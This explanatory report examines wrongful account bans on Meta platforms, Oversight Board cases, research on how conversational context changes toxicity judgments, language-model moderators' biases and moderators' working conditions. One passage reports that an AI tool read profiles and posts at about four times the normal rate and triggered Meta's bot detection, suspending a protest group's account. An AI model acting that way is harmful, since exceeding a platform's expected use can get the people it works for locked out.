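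In South Korea, the communications regulator asked Meta for a written explanation in July 2025. The Korea Herald reported an apology for users' "frustration", which does not concede that any particular ban was wrong. Claims that Meta Korea acknowledged excessive blocking go further than that apology.

The largest count comes from Brazil. Sampi's *Reclamações contra Meta por bloqueios crescem 585% em 2026* (2026) reports 73,300 complaints about undue suspensions and closures on Facebook and Instagram between January and September 2026. Users filed them on a government consumer site, and about 90% said they had gone to Meta first. The number was 585% higher than in all of 2025, which implies about 10,700 complaints that year. It may have risen because Meta closed more accounts or because more people learned about the site.

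Counts like this can also mix different problems. The Brazilian group CTRL+Z collected 1,187 reports of restrictions on Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp and X, but only 13% were about permanent bans, while about a third were about reduced reach.

Another wave of bans began on 3 November 2026, according to *11月再爆IG、FB停權潮！記者實測4步救號 附3大禁忌＋避坑指南*, an article from the Hong Kong news site HK01. It adds that in June Meta blamed an earlier wave on a technical error in age verification and automated review, and promised that most accounts were coming back. If HK01 reported this correctly, Meta's June admission was much broader than the Korean apology.

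### Errors that Meta admitted, and accounts it only restored

The strongest evidence of a mistake is Meta's own admission in the case of Madison Archer, an Australian beautician. Meta permanently disabled her Instagram account in June 2025, after she posted a video of herself with her daughter, and quickly refused her appeal. After ABC News in Australia asked about the case, the company restored the account and apologised, saying "we've got this wrong".

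Something similar happened to Sarah Jane Solomon in Maryland, whose Instagram account was about her dogs. CBS News reported that Meta accused her of child exploitation, then told the family "We got this wrong" after a local station intervened.

When Meta restores an account without admitting a mistake, that is weaker evidence of a wrongful ban, because Meta may have forgiven a real violation or decided that a permanent ban was too harsh. Jane Ross-Davie, a nutrition coach in New Zealand, was locked out for nine months before she learned that the trigger was an image of her toddler running around at the beach. She thought it was good that Meta flagged the image, but she thought the company should have asked her to remove it and left her accounts open.

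| Case | Outcome | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Archer, Australia | Restored after ABC's inquiry | Error admitted by Meta |
| Solomon, Maryland | Restored after a station intervened | Error admitted by Meta |
| No Kings, United States | Restored the same day | Error admitted by Meta, with a cause |
| SAVOY, a business in Orlando | Still closed | Owner says Meta found no violation and apologised, then closed the account permanently |
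| Anthem, a business in Orlando | Restored after six days | Restoration only |
| Ross-Davie, New Zealand | Restored after nine months | Restoration and a trigger |
| McDowall, New Zealand | Still suspended in October 2026 | Complaint only |

These cases show that Meta's ordinary appeals can miss mistakes that the company recognises after a reporter contacts it. They can't give an error rate, because journalists choose whom to write about. New Zealand's business ministry tried to give people another way to reach Meta and forwarded 457 matters from about 192 people and businesses, but it doesn't know how many accounts Meta reinstated as a result.

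Missing context doesn't obviously explain the first two admitted errors. Archer thought anyone who watched her video would see that she wasn't exploiting a child. If she is right, either software misread the video or a person did, despite having the necessary evidence on the screen.

Meta suspended the Instagram account of No Kings, a coalition that organises protests against Donald Trump, on 17 October 2026, during nationwide demonstrations. The suspension was triggered by the account's activity rather than by a post. The Straits Times' *Meta says Claude AI tool triggered No Kings Instagram suspension* reports that an AI tool had been reading profiles, posts and hashtags at about four times the normal rate, which Meta's security system classified as bot activity. Stone had at first blamed unusually frequent posting, sharing or commenting, so even Meta needed a day to identify which behaviour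 had caused the suspension.

When an account has been hacked, the missing evidence is often context. In July 2026 The New York Times profiled several people who had lost accounts, and Meta restored some of them after the newspaper asked. Two of those accounts had been hacked beforehand. An intruder's post can break a rule in a way that the surrounding thread wouldn't excuse. The login record clears the owner, but it is not among the things Meta told the Board it assesses when users report an account.

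### When one closure spreads to other accounts

Meta links accounts across its services, so a mistake on one can close others that nobody has examined. Fran Ñurinda, a Nicaraguan journalist in Berlin, told the German digital-policy site netzpolitik.org that he lost two Instagram accounts, one for a podcast and one for an equipment rental service, because Meta had closed the Facebook account linked to them. According to *Metas Willkür unterworfen*, the site's article about such bans, he followed a link to appeal and learned that Meta was checking his documents, though he hadn't submitted any.

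Reversing a mistaken decision may not lift every penalty that followed from it. An anonymous American wrote to the Oversight Board that Meta had withdrawn a false child exploitation flag and restored a Facebook account, but left the linked Instagram account closed. The Board published this comment without verifying it. If it is accurate, the failure resembles one at Discord, where bans remained after staff had cleared the users.

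### Appeals that close within minutes

Jasmine Ault of Toronto lost a 20-year-old Facebook account and two Instagram accounts on 24 September 2026. Meta told her only that the Facebook account "doesn't follow our rules", according to Barrie 360's *Canadian says Meta won't let her talk to a human* (2026), a Canadian Press report. She hadn't posted on Facebook for years. She suspected a hacker because she found a record of suspicious login attempts and Meta had associated her phone number with someone in India.

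TechRadar's *Meta deleted 20 years of one woman’s ‘digital memories’* reports, citing CBC News, that Meta closed her case within minutes of her appeal and ruled out further appeals. She then paid US$14.99 for Meta Verified, a subscription for which Meta promises help from human agents, but got another chatbot, which told her she had reached her limit of support interactions.

Nobody outside Meta knows why it closed her accounts, so the error she alleges is unconfirmed. But the appeal could hardly have tested her explanation. To check whether a hacker was responsible, Meta would have needed to compare the recent logins with her earlier ones, and perhaps ask her about the Indian connection.

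Eric Cunningham, a teacher in Chicago whose appeal also failed within minutes, concluded that the review was "clearly not done by a person". He may be right, as Constantin (2026), in *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts*, writes that the only way to appeal a wrongful ban is often through more AI. But speed alone doesn't prove it. Meta took four minutes to reject the appeal over the "cowardly bot" comment and called that normal. A person can reread one comment in that time, but not the history of a 20-year-old account.

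An automated appeal can work when it receives relevant new evidence. HK01's reporter, who at one point had seven suspended Instagram accounts, recovered one within minutes of completing identity checks. A selfie and an identity card can show that an account belongs to a real person, but they are not evidence of why a mother filmed her daughter.

A user's best evidence can also arrive too late, as the police letter did in the Google case. One commenter told the Board that Meta had disabled her accounts over copyright complaints that the rights holder later withdrew. She had the retraction notices but no further appeal in which to use them.

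### The Al-Shifa video: the same score twice

The 2023 Al-Shifa Hospital case concerned a removed video, not a closed account, but it shows how an appeal can merely repeat the first decision, because Meta relied on a classifier score for both the removal and the appeal.

Meta's lower confidence thresholds for the region that autumn could determine the outcome of such an appeal. Suppose Meta normally removes videos scoring above 0.95 and lowers the threshold to 0.80 in October. A video scoring 0.85 would have stayed up in September but comes down in October. If the appeal uses the same score and threshold, it fails, whether the user meant to document an attack or celebrate it. If Meta has since restored the 0.95 threshold, the appeal succeeds, even though nobody has learned anything new about the video.

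There is a serious case for lowering thresholds in a war, when incitement can get people killed and moderators can't keep up. With invented numbers, the trade might look like this:

| Removal threshold | Violating videos removed | Permitted videos removed | Permitted share of removals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 950 | 50 | 5% |
| 0.80 | 2,150 | 850 | about 28% |

The lower threshold catches 1,200 more violations and removes 800 more permitted videos. A platform could reasonably accept that if appeals restored the permitted videos within hours. An appeal that reuses the score and the lower threshold restores none of them. The platform therefore needs more human reviewers for appeals when it relies most on software for removals.

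In its June 2026 decision, the Board criticised automated appeals that rerun a case while "expecting different results with the same inputs". An automated review reversed the No Kings suspension after about an hour, but it may have used a different test or more recent data than the original decision. Meta has not explained what the review examined.

### The Oversight Board's first decision on a closed account

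In 2025 Meta permanently disabled an Instagram account with more than 70,000 followers. It referred the case to the Board with five of the account's posts, made between December 2024 and July 2025. Two showed a female journalist's face with a bullseye over it. A third called her a "whore". The others contained an anti-gay slur against politicians and a photograph of a couple apparently having oral sex on public transport, with a call for their deportation.

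On 4 June 2026 the Board upheld the closure. It found that the bullseye posts were credible threats to shoot the journalist and encouraged others to do so. Neither post was figurative or part of a political argument that might have justified leaving it up. The account was close to the strike threshold but hadn't reached it. Meta closed it because of the danger to the journalist.

The ban was correct but late. Meta acted on the threats only after the journalist complained to employees she knew, who escalated her complaint twice. After the first escalation, Meta removed the "whore" post and recorded a strike, but left the threats online. Meta identified the threats only in the second review, which led to the ban. The Board pointed out that a user without such contacts would have had no recourse.

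A reviewer needs little context to recognize a bullseye over a face as a threat, and one of the two posts contained nothing else intelligible. The main failure was that nobody reviewed the posts promptly. Context did matter for judging how dangerous the man was. The journalist told the Board that he had a history of violence and had stalked her offline, which no reviewer could have learned from the pictures. The Board accepted that Meta might not have known this when the threats appeared, but thought the company could have asked her once she complained.

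A reviewer who sees only part of a reported account can miss a violation or penalize an innocent user. Suppose the reviewer sees only the ten latest posts. If a man threatens a journalist and then posts ten pictures of his lunch, the reviewer won't see the threat. If a hacker takes over a woman's account and posts ten advertisements for drugs, the reviewer will see those but none of her 20 years of ordinary posts. Showing more posts would help in both cases, but they would take longer to read.

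Earlier penalties had not changed the man's behaviour. Meta had restricted his account ten times, seven of them for 30 days, but each restriction only stopped him from livestreaming, so he could still publish the pictures. The Board suggested that making an account temporarily read-only would be a better response to harmful posts. It also wanted Meta to have the option of a long but temporary suspension for serious violations with mitigating circumstances. Such a suspension could limit the damage when Meta misjudges someone, because an innocent user would eventually get their account back.

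Meta's broad criteria for closing accounts also worried the Board. Factors such as recent activity leave reviewers free to consider context, but two reviewers may reach different decisions from the same evidence. Detailed instructions would make reviewers more consistent but could lead them to miss a threat that the instructions didn't anticipate. The Board asked for a more detailed framework that still leaves room for judgment.

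The Board received more than 750 public comments that met its terms. Most came from users who didn't understand why Meta had closed their accounts or thought the reason was wrong. Many denied posting anything related to child exploitation, and others said strangers had taken over their accounts. The Board took these comments as a sign of widespread demand for fairer treatment. It did not investigate each closure, so the comments can't be counted as 750 confirmed errors. People with a grievance were also more likely to write in than people whose appeals had succeeded.

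### Principles without a duty to reply

Because the case was a pilot, the Board issued guiding principles for the whole industry and made no formal recommendations to Meta. MediaPost's *Meta Oversight Board Challenges Account-Banning Process* and RNZ's report both describe the principles as recommendations. The difference matters because Meta must answer formal recommendations within 60 days.

Several of the principles would give whoever decides an appeal more information. Users should be able to see their past violations and the reason for the closure, explain themselves in writing, and perhaps choose a label such as satire or news reporting. The Board wants platforms to prioritize human review in edge cases, especially when they close an account over a single violation. It also asks them to publish how many accounts they close by each route and under which rule, which would at least show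 how many people the one-violation route affects.

When the Board took the case in January, Meta posted *Account Ban for Targeting Public Figures* (2026), in which it promised to implement the Board's decision. The Board upheld the ban, so Meta had nothing to reverse. RNZ asked Meta whether it would adopt the Board's wider proposals, but Meta had not answered by 30 October 2026.

The Board expects to make formal recommendations in later account cases, and it announced another such case on 2 December 2026. The Oversight Board's *Meta's Approach To Disabling Accounts To Be Examined in Authoritarian Profile Case* (2026) labels the case a user appeal, although according to its text Meta referred the case and the user never appealed. The account's profile picture was a historic photograph of Ion Antonescu, Romania's wartime dictator, with a leader of the fascist Iron Guard. The account's name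 contained a racial slur and a reference to Jewish people.

After two users reported the account, a human reviewer found that the picture broke the rule on dangerous organisations, and Meta disabled the account. Meta says it would also have removed the picture from an ordinary post, but treated it as more serious in a profile, where it signals what the account stands for. The slur in the name supports that reading. The reviewer had little other evidence, because the account had posted nothing but the picture.

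Meta acknowledges that it sometimes disables an account because of one such element alone. Suppose a historian uses the same photograph as the profile picture of an account about the crimes of the Iron Guard. A reviewer would have to read her posts to learn that she was condemning the men in it.

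## What experiments show about judging with and without context

The cases so far don't show how often missing context changes a decision. To estimate this, researchers have had people judge the same posts with and without the surrounding conversation. About one label in 20 changed for ordinary comments, but more than a third changed for posts that looked abusive on their own. Review queues contain many posts of that kind.

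### The same comments, judged both ways

In *Toxicity Detection*, Pavlopoulos, Sorensen and colleagues (2020) took 250 random replies from Wikipedia's talk pages, where editors discuss articles. Paid online workers judged whether each reply was toxic, meaning rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to drive someone out of a discussion. One group of 23 workers saw only the reply, while a separate group of 19 also saw the comment it answered and the title of the discussion. Three people from each group judged each reply, and the researchers averaged each group's three answers and rounded to a yes or no.

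The workers without context judged 11 replies toxic, and those with context judged 16 toxic. The two groups disagreed about 13 replies, or 5.2%, of which nine seemed toxic only with context and four only without it. One of those four was an editor's question about burning gay people, which was a reply to a remark about the flame on a gay pride emblem.

In a larger test, one set of workers judged 10,000 comments alone and another judged 10,000 different comments in context. The workers labeled 0.6% of comments toxic without context and 1.5% with it. Since no comment was judged both ways, this test can't show how many labels context would change.

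Menini, Palmero Aprosio and Tonelli (2021), in *Abuse is Contextual, What about NLP?*, found a large effect in the opposite direction. They used 8,018 English tweets that each had at least one earlier tweet in the thread. Crowd workers first judged the tweets with all the earlier ones visible. About three months later, workers from the same pool judged the tweets alone. By majority vote of three workers, 1,472 tweets (18%) were abusive when read alone and 800 (10%) when read in context. At least 672 labels (8.4%) therefore changed, and more did if some tweets that looked harmless alone were judged abusive in context.

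Much of the difference came from swearing. The correlation between swear words and the label "abusive" was 0.77 for tweets read alone and 0.39 for tweets read in context. In one example, a user swears as he says he is hanging up. Read alone, the tweet could be an angry end to a call, but it was a joking reply to someone's plan for a sweary phone call.

Context seemed to reduce abuse labels more in longer threads. When there was one earlier tweet, workers called 20% of tweets abusive without context and 12% with it. When there were more than five, they called 14% abusive without context and 6% with it. Context reduced the number of abuse labels by 42% in the shortest threads and 56% in the longest.

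The Twitter sample may overstate how often context shows that a post is harmless. The researchers could retrieve only 38% of the abusive tweets in the original collection, compared with 55% of the others, because users had deleted some tweets and Twitter had suspended some accounts. If the worst tweets were the most likely to disappear, the remaining ones would include a higher share of jokes.

*Toxicity Detection can be Sensitive to the Conversational Context* (Xenos, Pavlopoulos and colleagues, 2021) is the largest of these comparisons on identical posts, with 10,000 comments from news sites. Five new raters judged each comment alongside the comment it replied to, and the researchers compared their answers with existing ratings made without that context. With context, the share of raters who called a comment toxic fell for 24.3% of comments, rose for 9.6% and stayed the same for the rest.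 When the researchers used these scores to label each comment either toxic or not toxic, 5.3% of the labels changed.

| Study | Posts | Context shown | Toxic or abusive without context | With context | Labels changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pavlopoulos and colleagues | 250 Wikipedia comments | Parent and title | 4.4% | 6.4% | 5.2% |
| Menini and colleagues | 8,018 tweets | All earlier tweets | 18% | 10% | At least 8.4% |
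| Xenos and colleagues | 10,000 news comments | Parent | Fewer comments scored above 20% toxic in context | | 5.3% |

Xenos and colleagues say their result is consistent with the Wikipedia study, but the counts published in 2020 show a rise. *Graphically Speaking* (2025), a paper on detecting abuse from whole conversations, treats the early results as conflicting and cites two more studies in which context changed people's judgments.

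Some of the changes are noise, because two groups of raters will disagree about a few comments even when both see the same thing. The number of raters also affects the scores, and Xenos and colleagues report ten original raters per comment but five new ones. Suppose every rater has a 3% chance of objecting to a harmless comment, whether or not they see the parent comment. The original group of ten is more likely than the new group of five to include someone who objects, so the score would fall for about 23% of these comments and rise for about 14% even though context made no difference.

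That would account for much of the pattern in the news comments. But *"You" Is Not Toxic* (Yue and Vance, 2026), which used the full collection those comments came from, reports that most comments in that collection had only four original raters. With four raters, the same invented example gives falls for about 11% and rises for about 13%, so chance could no longer explain why falls were so much more common.

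### Why the totals moved in opposite directions

The Wikipedia and Twitter results conflict less than they seem to. Of the 11 Wikipedia comments that looked toxic without context, four (36%) looked acceptable with it. Of the 239 that looked acceptable without context, nine (4%) looked toxic with it. Context was much more likely to change the judgment of a comment that had looked toxic, but there were so few of these that the number judged toxic still rose, from 11 to 16.

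The Twitter sample had far more posts that looked abusive on their own, because it came from a collection that other researchers had built to study abuse. Of those 1,472 tweets, at least 672 (46%) were no longer labeled abusive when judged in context.

Eleven comments are too few for a precise estimate. The 95% confidence interval around 36% runs from about 15% to 65%, and a second group would have cleared some of the 11 by chance. The Twitter figure is more reliable, since random disagreement would have affected both rounds about equally and left the total roughly unchanged.

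The two sites also differ in how people are rude. On a talk page, "Great argument!" can be a sarcastic reply to an insult, and a rater who sees only those two words will miss the sarcasm. On Twitter, friends swear at each other for fun. A platform that shows its reviewers more context should therefore expect some additional removals along with the restorations.

The 46% figure from Twitter is a better guide to a review queue than the 5% figure, because software fills the queue with posts that look like violations. The 5% comes mostly from comments that nobody would have flagged. Still, the 46% can't be applied directly to a platform, because many flagged items are spam or standalone posts with no conversation to show, and what crowd workers find abusive may differ from what a classifier flags.

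Innocent posts about racism can resemble violations because users who quote a racist remark made to them repeat its words. *Linguistically Differentiating Acts and Recalls of Racial Microaggressions on Social Media* (Gunturi, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) compared 2,000 posts containing subtle racist remarks with 1,264 in which Black users recalled being the target of such remarks. Both kinds of post discussed appearance, criminality and sexual stereotypes, and both used first-person pronouns and language about outsiders.

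Yet a language model trained on these posts distinguished the two kinds with 95.4% accuracy from the text alone. If platforms remove such accounts of racism, they may often be misreading them, because the text itself shows who is speaking. Real moderation queues would be harder, because the researchers selected and checked the test posts by hand.

Comments that depend on context are also unevenly distributed. Xenos and colleagues trained a model to predict which comments raters would judge differently if they saw the parent comment, then gave raters 250 comments the model had picked and 250 random ones. Raters found the parent comment useful more often for the model's picks, and seeing it changed their scores more. The share of context-dependent comments in a random sample can therefore be far lower than the share in a group that software has selected.

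### When language models do the judging

Earlier toxicity classifiers gained little from seeing the conversation. Pavlopoulos and colleagues tried several designs that took in the parent comment and found no improvement. In the later study of news comments, Google's Perspective, a widely used toxicity scorer, made smaller errors with the parent attached, but only on comments whose human ratings depended on context. Such comments were too rare to affect the average, which may explain the earlier result.

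Yue and Vance tested seven language models that could replace Google's Perspective in research after it closes at the end of 2026. They compared the models' labels with crowd ratings of 1.25 million news comments. The models tended to treat the word "you" as a sign of toxicity. Claude Haiku 5.5 flagged 12% of harmless comments with no "you" or similar word, but 51% of those with four or more. A single human rater flagged 6% and 10% of these groups, respectively. Haiku flagged "I recommend you also read this awesome article", but not the same sentence with "they" in place of "you".

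This error mainly affects replies, which are also the posts that most need context. Among comments that raters considered harmless, 23% of thread openers addressed someone in the second person, compared with 61% of comments at least six replies down. Toxicity fell slightly as threads got deeper according to the crowd's labels, but rose by almost one percentage point with each level of reply according to Haiku's.

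Showing Haiku the parent comment made the false rise larger. The crowd workers who supplied the answers treated as correct had not seen the parent comment, so Haiku could occasionally have been right where they were wrong. But Haiku had the same problem with "you" when neither it nor the workers saw the parent comment, so the workers' missing context can't explain the whole discrepancy.

Models and people also reacted differently to context in another test. The researchers calculated how much likelier a reply was to be toxic if the comment it answered was toxic:

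risk ratio = P(reply is toxic | parent is toxic) / P(reply is toxic | parent is not toxic).

When the parent was shown, the ratio rose from 2.48 to 3.36 for human raters but fell for every language model tested. A platform therefore can't assume that a model will use the conversation as a person would.

The ratio rises if context leads people to condemn more replies to insults, but also if it leads them to clear more replies to civil comments, so it does not show whether context made them stricter. The first change would have hurt the Protester in the "cowardly bot" case, who was answering somebody rude, while the second would help the writer of the cheese-board reply.

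### What Reddit's moderators leave the queue to find

Crowd workers see only what the researcher shows them, while Reddit moderators can look for more context. Volunteers moderate each of Reddit's communities, called subreddits. Their review queue collects posts and comments that users have reported or software has filtered.

Bajpai and Chandrasekharan (2025), in *Think about it like you're a firefighter*, surveyed 110 of these moderators, who together looked after 408 communities and had about five years' experience on average. The survey combined multiple-choice questions with open ones that let moderators describe their routines in their own words.

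More than 84% of respondents at least sometimes left the queue during a review to look for context. They most commonly did so to read the surrounding conversation, which helped them judge tone and see whether a quarrel was escalating. Others checked the user's history to distinguish a single lapse from a pattern, or looked up earlier decisions by fellow moderators. A few left Reddit to check facts. One, who moderates a community about books, searched the web to find out whether a cover belonged to a real book.

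Moderators disagreed about how much of a user's history was fair to consider. One checked a user's behaviour across Reddit when a comment might be sarcastic. Another refused to punish users for anything they did outside the community. More context can therefore make decisions less consistent unless a rule specifies which context counts.

Reddit's newer queue can show part of the discussion in a panel beside the reported item, but some moderators who used that queue still went elsewhere for context. They may not have known about the panel or trusted it, or they may have switched to another version for difficult cases. Of the 110 respondents, 72 used the mobile app, which has no such panel, and 53 used the old site. Most used more than one version, so the survey can't show how well the panel works.

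Leaving the queue also doesn't mean the context changed the decision. After finding a violation, one respondent opened the thread because other people in the conversation were probably breaking rules too, and the original comment still came down. Others left because they had to use a different page to ban someone.

The sample probably overrepresents committed moderators. The researchers found communities through people who posted in forums about moderating, invited the moderators of 1,400 of those communities, and relied on volunteers to answer. They stopped recruiting early because an unrelated study had made Reddit users distrustful of researchers. The answers are also self-reports, so a moderator who skips the thread when busy may still say she normally reads it.

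The survey shows that many experienced moderators consider the queue insufficient for some decisions. They can also put off a difficult case, which a contractor with hundreds of items left may not be able to do. "Better to wait than to act too fast and regret it," wrote one moderator, who sometimes left difficult cases for a colleague.

### The Bluesky audit and its missing threads

Bluesky publishes the labels that its moderators and software attach to posts, so outsiders can check them. *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* sampled 1,000 posts that Bluesky had labelled in 2025 as harmful in some way, about 111 for each of nine labels. Two of the paper's researchers judged whether each post was safe or unsafe under Bluesky's policies, and a third settled disagreements. They judged 83.7% of the posts unsafe, in agreement with Bluesky.

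The annotators saw each reply without the thread it belonged to. They agreed with Bluesky on 90.9% of posts that started a thread but only 71.5% of replies, and they often noted that they needed more context. The researchers suggest that Bluesky's moderators may have seen conversations that the annotators couldn't.

This limits what the audit can show about Bluesky's accuracy. When an annotator calls a labelled reply safe, either Bluesky punished a harmless remark or the annotator missed an insult that only the thread would reveal. Agreement doesn't establish that the label was right either, because if Bluesky's moderator also saw the reply alone, both may have mistaken the same joke for a threat. Meta's precision figures could also count such shared mistakes as correct decisions.

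It is tempting to blame the whole gap between 90.9% and 71.5% on the missing threads. The results for individual labels don't support that:

| Bluesky's label | Agreement on posts that start a thread | Agreement on replies |
|---|---|---|
| Rude | 2 of 3 posts | 50.5% of 109 |
| Intolerant | 60.9% of 23 | 68.2% of 88 |
| Threat | 81.2% of 16 | 90.5% of 95 |
| All nine labels | 90.9% of 628 | 71.5% of 372 |

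For threats and intolerance, the annotators agreed with Bluesky's labels more often on replies than on posts that start a thread. Overall agreement was lower on replies largely because replies are concentrated under labels such as "rude", which people disagree about anyway, while most posts that start a thread were labelled for sexual or graphic content, which is easier to recognise.

A rough calculation can separate the two effects. If, under each label, the annotators had agreed on replies as often as on posts that start a thread, they would have agreed on about 74% of replies. That is close to the actual 71.5%, which leaves little for missing context to explain. But the calculation depends heavily on the three "rude" posts that started threads. If the annotators had changed their minds about one of them, the 74% would become 64% or 84%.

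The audit's estimate of what Bluesky misses is also based on small numbers. In a separate random sample of 1,000 posts, the annotators found 27 unsafe ones, and Bluesky had labelled six of these (22%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 11% to 41%). The annotators didn't see the threads here either, so they may have missed harmful replies or marked harmless ones as unsafe.

### Whether a flag sways the person who checks it

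In all the rating experiments above, people judged posts without being told that software had flagged them, whereas a reviewer at a platform usually knows that something brought the post to her queue. In the annotation experiment described earlier, people were less likely to correct wrong AI suggestions when doing so took extra effort, but these people were not moderating a platform.

*Power Echoes* studies a task closer to moderation. Its 50 participants read real disputes between customers and businesses from Dianping, a Chinese review site, and rated on a five-point scale which side they supported. One group judged the disputes unaided, while the other group also received suggestions they believed came from AI.

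The unaided group showed five biases towards the more powerful side, such as favouring a business that invoked its formal rights or threatened a penalty. The suggestions weakened or removed most of these biases, but strengthened one and introduced another.

The experiment could not measure blind deference. The researchers wrote the suggestions themselves, using judgments from real moderators, and made sure they were good, so people who followed them may simply have been persuaded. Measuring blind deference would have required including bad suggestions, or presenting the same suggestion to some people as AI and to others as a colleague's opinion. The paper cites earlier work in which moderators relied too much on algorithms, but its own experiment doesn't test whether a reviewer would reject a false flag.

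Language models can be swayed in a similar way. *Hate Personified* (2024) added made-up voting percentages to posts and asked two models, FlanT5-XXL and GPT-3.5, whether the posts were hateful. The models gave the percentages more weight than the posts. Both models are old, and newer ones may do better. Still, a platform that uses one model to check another's decision would be wise to test whether the second model's answer changes when it isn't shown the first model's score.

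The evidence therefore indicates that suggestions from software, and the effort of disagreeing with them, can affect people's judgments. These experiments did not measure how often trained reviewers confirm a wrong flag just because the software raised it.

### From changed labels to wrongful penalties

None of the studies described here measured wrongful penalties. The experiments with and without context recorded raters' opinions of a post, and nobody received a strike or lost an account as a result. The Bluesky audit examined real moderation but did not track how the labels affected users. By default, a "rude" label hides a post from people's feeds, so a wrong label can reduce the number of people who see the post without appearing in any count of removals.

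A label that changes with context leads to a wrongful penalty only if the platform's rules, correctly applied, would permit the post, a reviewer who can't see the context removes it, and the removal leads to a penalty that no appeal reverses. The rating experiments mainly provide evidence about the reviewer's judgment. Even if a study found that context changes 46% of the labels in a queue, that figure wouldn't show how many accounts the platform wrongly closed.

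Raters and reviewers also answer different questions. Raters who are asked whether a comment is toxic can consider its tone and intent. Under Meta's rule on insults, reviewers had to decide whether "cowardly" described someone's character, and the conversation didn't affect the answer. The experiments may overstate the benefit of showing reviewers the thread when they apply a rule of that kind.

The experiments may understate the effect of missing context in other respects. Most showed only one earlier comment, although the Twitter study suggests that raters clear more posts when they see longer threads. None gave raters the account's login history or a doctor's letter, which mattered in some cases involving hacked accounts and medical photographs. Researchers also combined several people's answers, whereas on platforms a single reviewer often decides. If each of three raters independently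 makes a mistake 10% of the time, their majority is wrong only 2.8% of the time.

Professional reviewers have training and written guidance that crowd workers lack, which should reduce some errors, but they also work faster and under more pressure. Experienced moderators also disagree with one another. *Venire* (2024), a paper on panel review, notes that volunteer moderators do so at "modest, but concerning rates".

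People may not read the whole conversation even when a platform shows it to them. In early trials, Pavlopoulos and colleagues gave raters all the earlier comments in a discussion, and many raters began to ignore them completely. The researchers then cut the context down to the parent comment and the discussion title, and asked whether the parent was more or less toxic than the reply, so that raters had to look at it before answering.

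## How responsibility is divided among reviewers, contractors, platforms and software

Raters in an early trial ignored the preceding comments in a discussion, so the researchers redesigned the task. A platform whose reviewers miss context can also redesign the task, or it can blame the reviewers. The fair response depends on what the reviewers could see, how much time they had, and who set those conditions.

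### Four tests

In the invented cheese-board example, a reviewer removed a harmless reply about a cracker because her tool hid the photograph. She made the decision, but other people built the tool, wrote the rule and set her pace. Four questions help to divide the responsibility:

- **Cause:** whose action or omission led to the removal?
- **Knowledge:** who knew, or could easily have found out, that context was missing?
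- **Power:** who could have prevented the mistake at a reasonable cost?
- **Gain:** who benefits from the way the work is organised?

Helping to cause a removal is a weak test of responsibility by itself, because the friend who wrote "dry old cracker" also helped to cause it. What people knew and could change matters more, since it is hard to blame a reviewer for a photograph she couldn't see or a tool she couldn't repair. Benefiting from the process doesn't prove fault, but if a company saves money by giving reviewers less time, that is a reason for it to pay for the resulting mistakes.

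| | Cause | Knowledge | Power | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer with a broken tool | Made the decision | Only if the tool showed that something was missing | Could report the fault if she noticed it | Her wage |
| Reviewer who ignored visible context | Made the decision | Yes | Yes, if she had time to read it | Perhaps a bonus for speed |
| Contractor that sets the pace | Left too little time | Yes, from its own records and staff | Some, within its contract | Its fee |
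| Platform that designs tool, rule and queue | Supplied all three | Yes, if it checked what reviewers saw | The most | Cheaper and faster review |

A reviewer is at fault if she removes the reply when the photograph is on her screen and she has a minute to look at it. If she has only 20 seconds and has to click to see the photograph, much of the blame belongs to whoever set that pace.

As platforms grew, they also replaced loose guidelines with exhaustive rules so that moderators would need less individual judgment, according to Lawfare, a site about law and security. Users shouldn't have to depend on a particular reviewer's mood, but a company that tells reviewers not to use their own judgment takes on more responsibility for the results. The reviewers who removed the "cowardly bot" comment applied Meta's rule as written, so any fault in that decision lies with the rule.

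### Time, pay and the option not to decide

Technology companies typically hire moderators through chains of subcontractors. *Content moderation is a new factory floor of exploitation*, from the Institute for Human Rights and Business, argues that this puts legal and ethical distance between the companies and the working conditions. One moderator told Equidem, a labour-rights group, that he had to review 700 to 1,000 cases in a normal shift, averaging 7 to 12 seconds each. Even 1,000 cases at 12 seconds each would take only three hours and 20 minutes, so he may have spent the rest of the shift on other work, or those times may have applied only to some cases.

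Tania Chatterjee, who led a study of moderators in India, found that they routinely had about 1,500 items to review in eight hours, or 19 seconds each. The University of Queensland's *Judgement call* (2025) reports that moderators who shared their screens with her chose cases they could assess quickly and left the complex ones. On some platforms, removing a post took two steps and making it less visible took four, so moderators were more likely to remove it. Chatterjee concluded that posts that were innocent in context came down while some harmful ones stayed up. Her interviews and observations can explain how these errors happen, but they don't measure how often.

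A reviewer with that workload can't check many threads. If she opens the conversation for one item in ten and spends 20 extra seconds each time, her average rises from 19.2 to 21.2 seconds per item, and she finishes about 1,360 items, 140 short of her target.

A moderator who misses her target can lose money. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2025) reports that virtually all moderators' pay depends partly on performance targets, with bonuses of up to a quarter of total salary. Altiorem's *The hidden human cost of content moderation and data labelling*, a summary of a labour report, gives a higher maximum of about 70% and adds that employers withhold bonuses as discipline. A Colombian TikTok moderator told the Bureau, "You have to just work like a computer." Even if the maximum bonus is only a quarter of salary, a moderator has a strong reason not to open the thread.

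It is often unclear whether the contractor or the platform chose the target. Altiorem describes workers in Kenya whose employer forced them to do unpaid overtime to meet undisclosed client targets. A contractor in that position may be unable to slow the work without losing the client, but it can still tell the client that reviewers are skipping context and choose not to cut the pay of a reviewer who stops to read. In UNI Global Union's *The People Behind the Screens*, the moderators' unions call on technology companies to end unrealistic quotas throughout their supply chains and to have people oversee performance evaluations.

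Some reviewers may also have no way to decline a case. Suppose 60% of the replies that look like the cracker reply are insults, and a reviewer can't tell which without the thread. If she has to choose between "remove" and "keep", her best guess is to remove them all, which makes her wrong 40% of the time. A third button, for cases she can't judge, would let her pass them to someone who can see the thread.

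Mihalache and Szostak (2025), in *Wellbeing-Centered UX*, recommend features of this kind, including a way to ask for a second opinion and a clear route to a specialist. They describe moderation as demanding work with little autonomy, and they say reviewers may have to switch between several windows to check a user's history, which causes errors. It is unclear how many reviewers already have such a route to a specialist. Meta asked its moderators to flag uncertain cases before the Russian protests of January 2021, but it later dropped the idea of a broader route for political arguments. Reddit's volunteers can leave a hard case for a colleague.

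The companies gain far more from this arrangement than the moderators do. Meta made a net profit of $62 billion in 2024 and its contractor Teleperformance made $589 million, according to the Bureau, while outsourced Meta moderators in Ghana earned a base wage of £65 a month. Meta said its contractors must pay moderators fairly. These profits suggest that Meta could afford to give reviewers more time, but they don't show that it benefits from wrongful removals, which annoy users and attract bad press.

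### How an accuracy audit can punish the right answer

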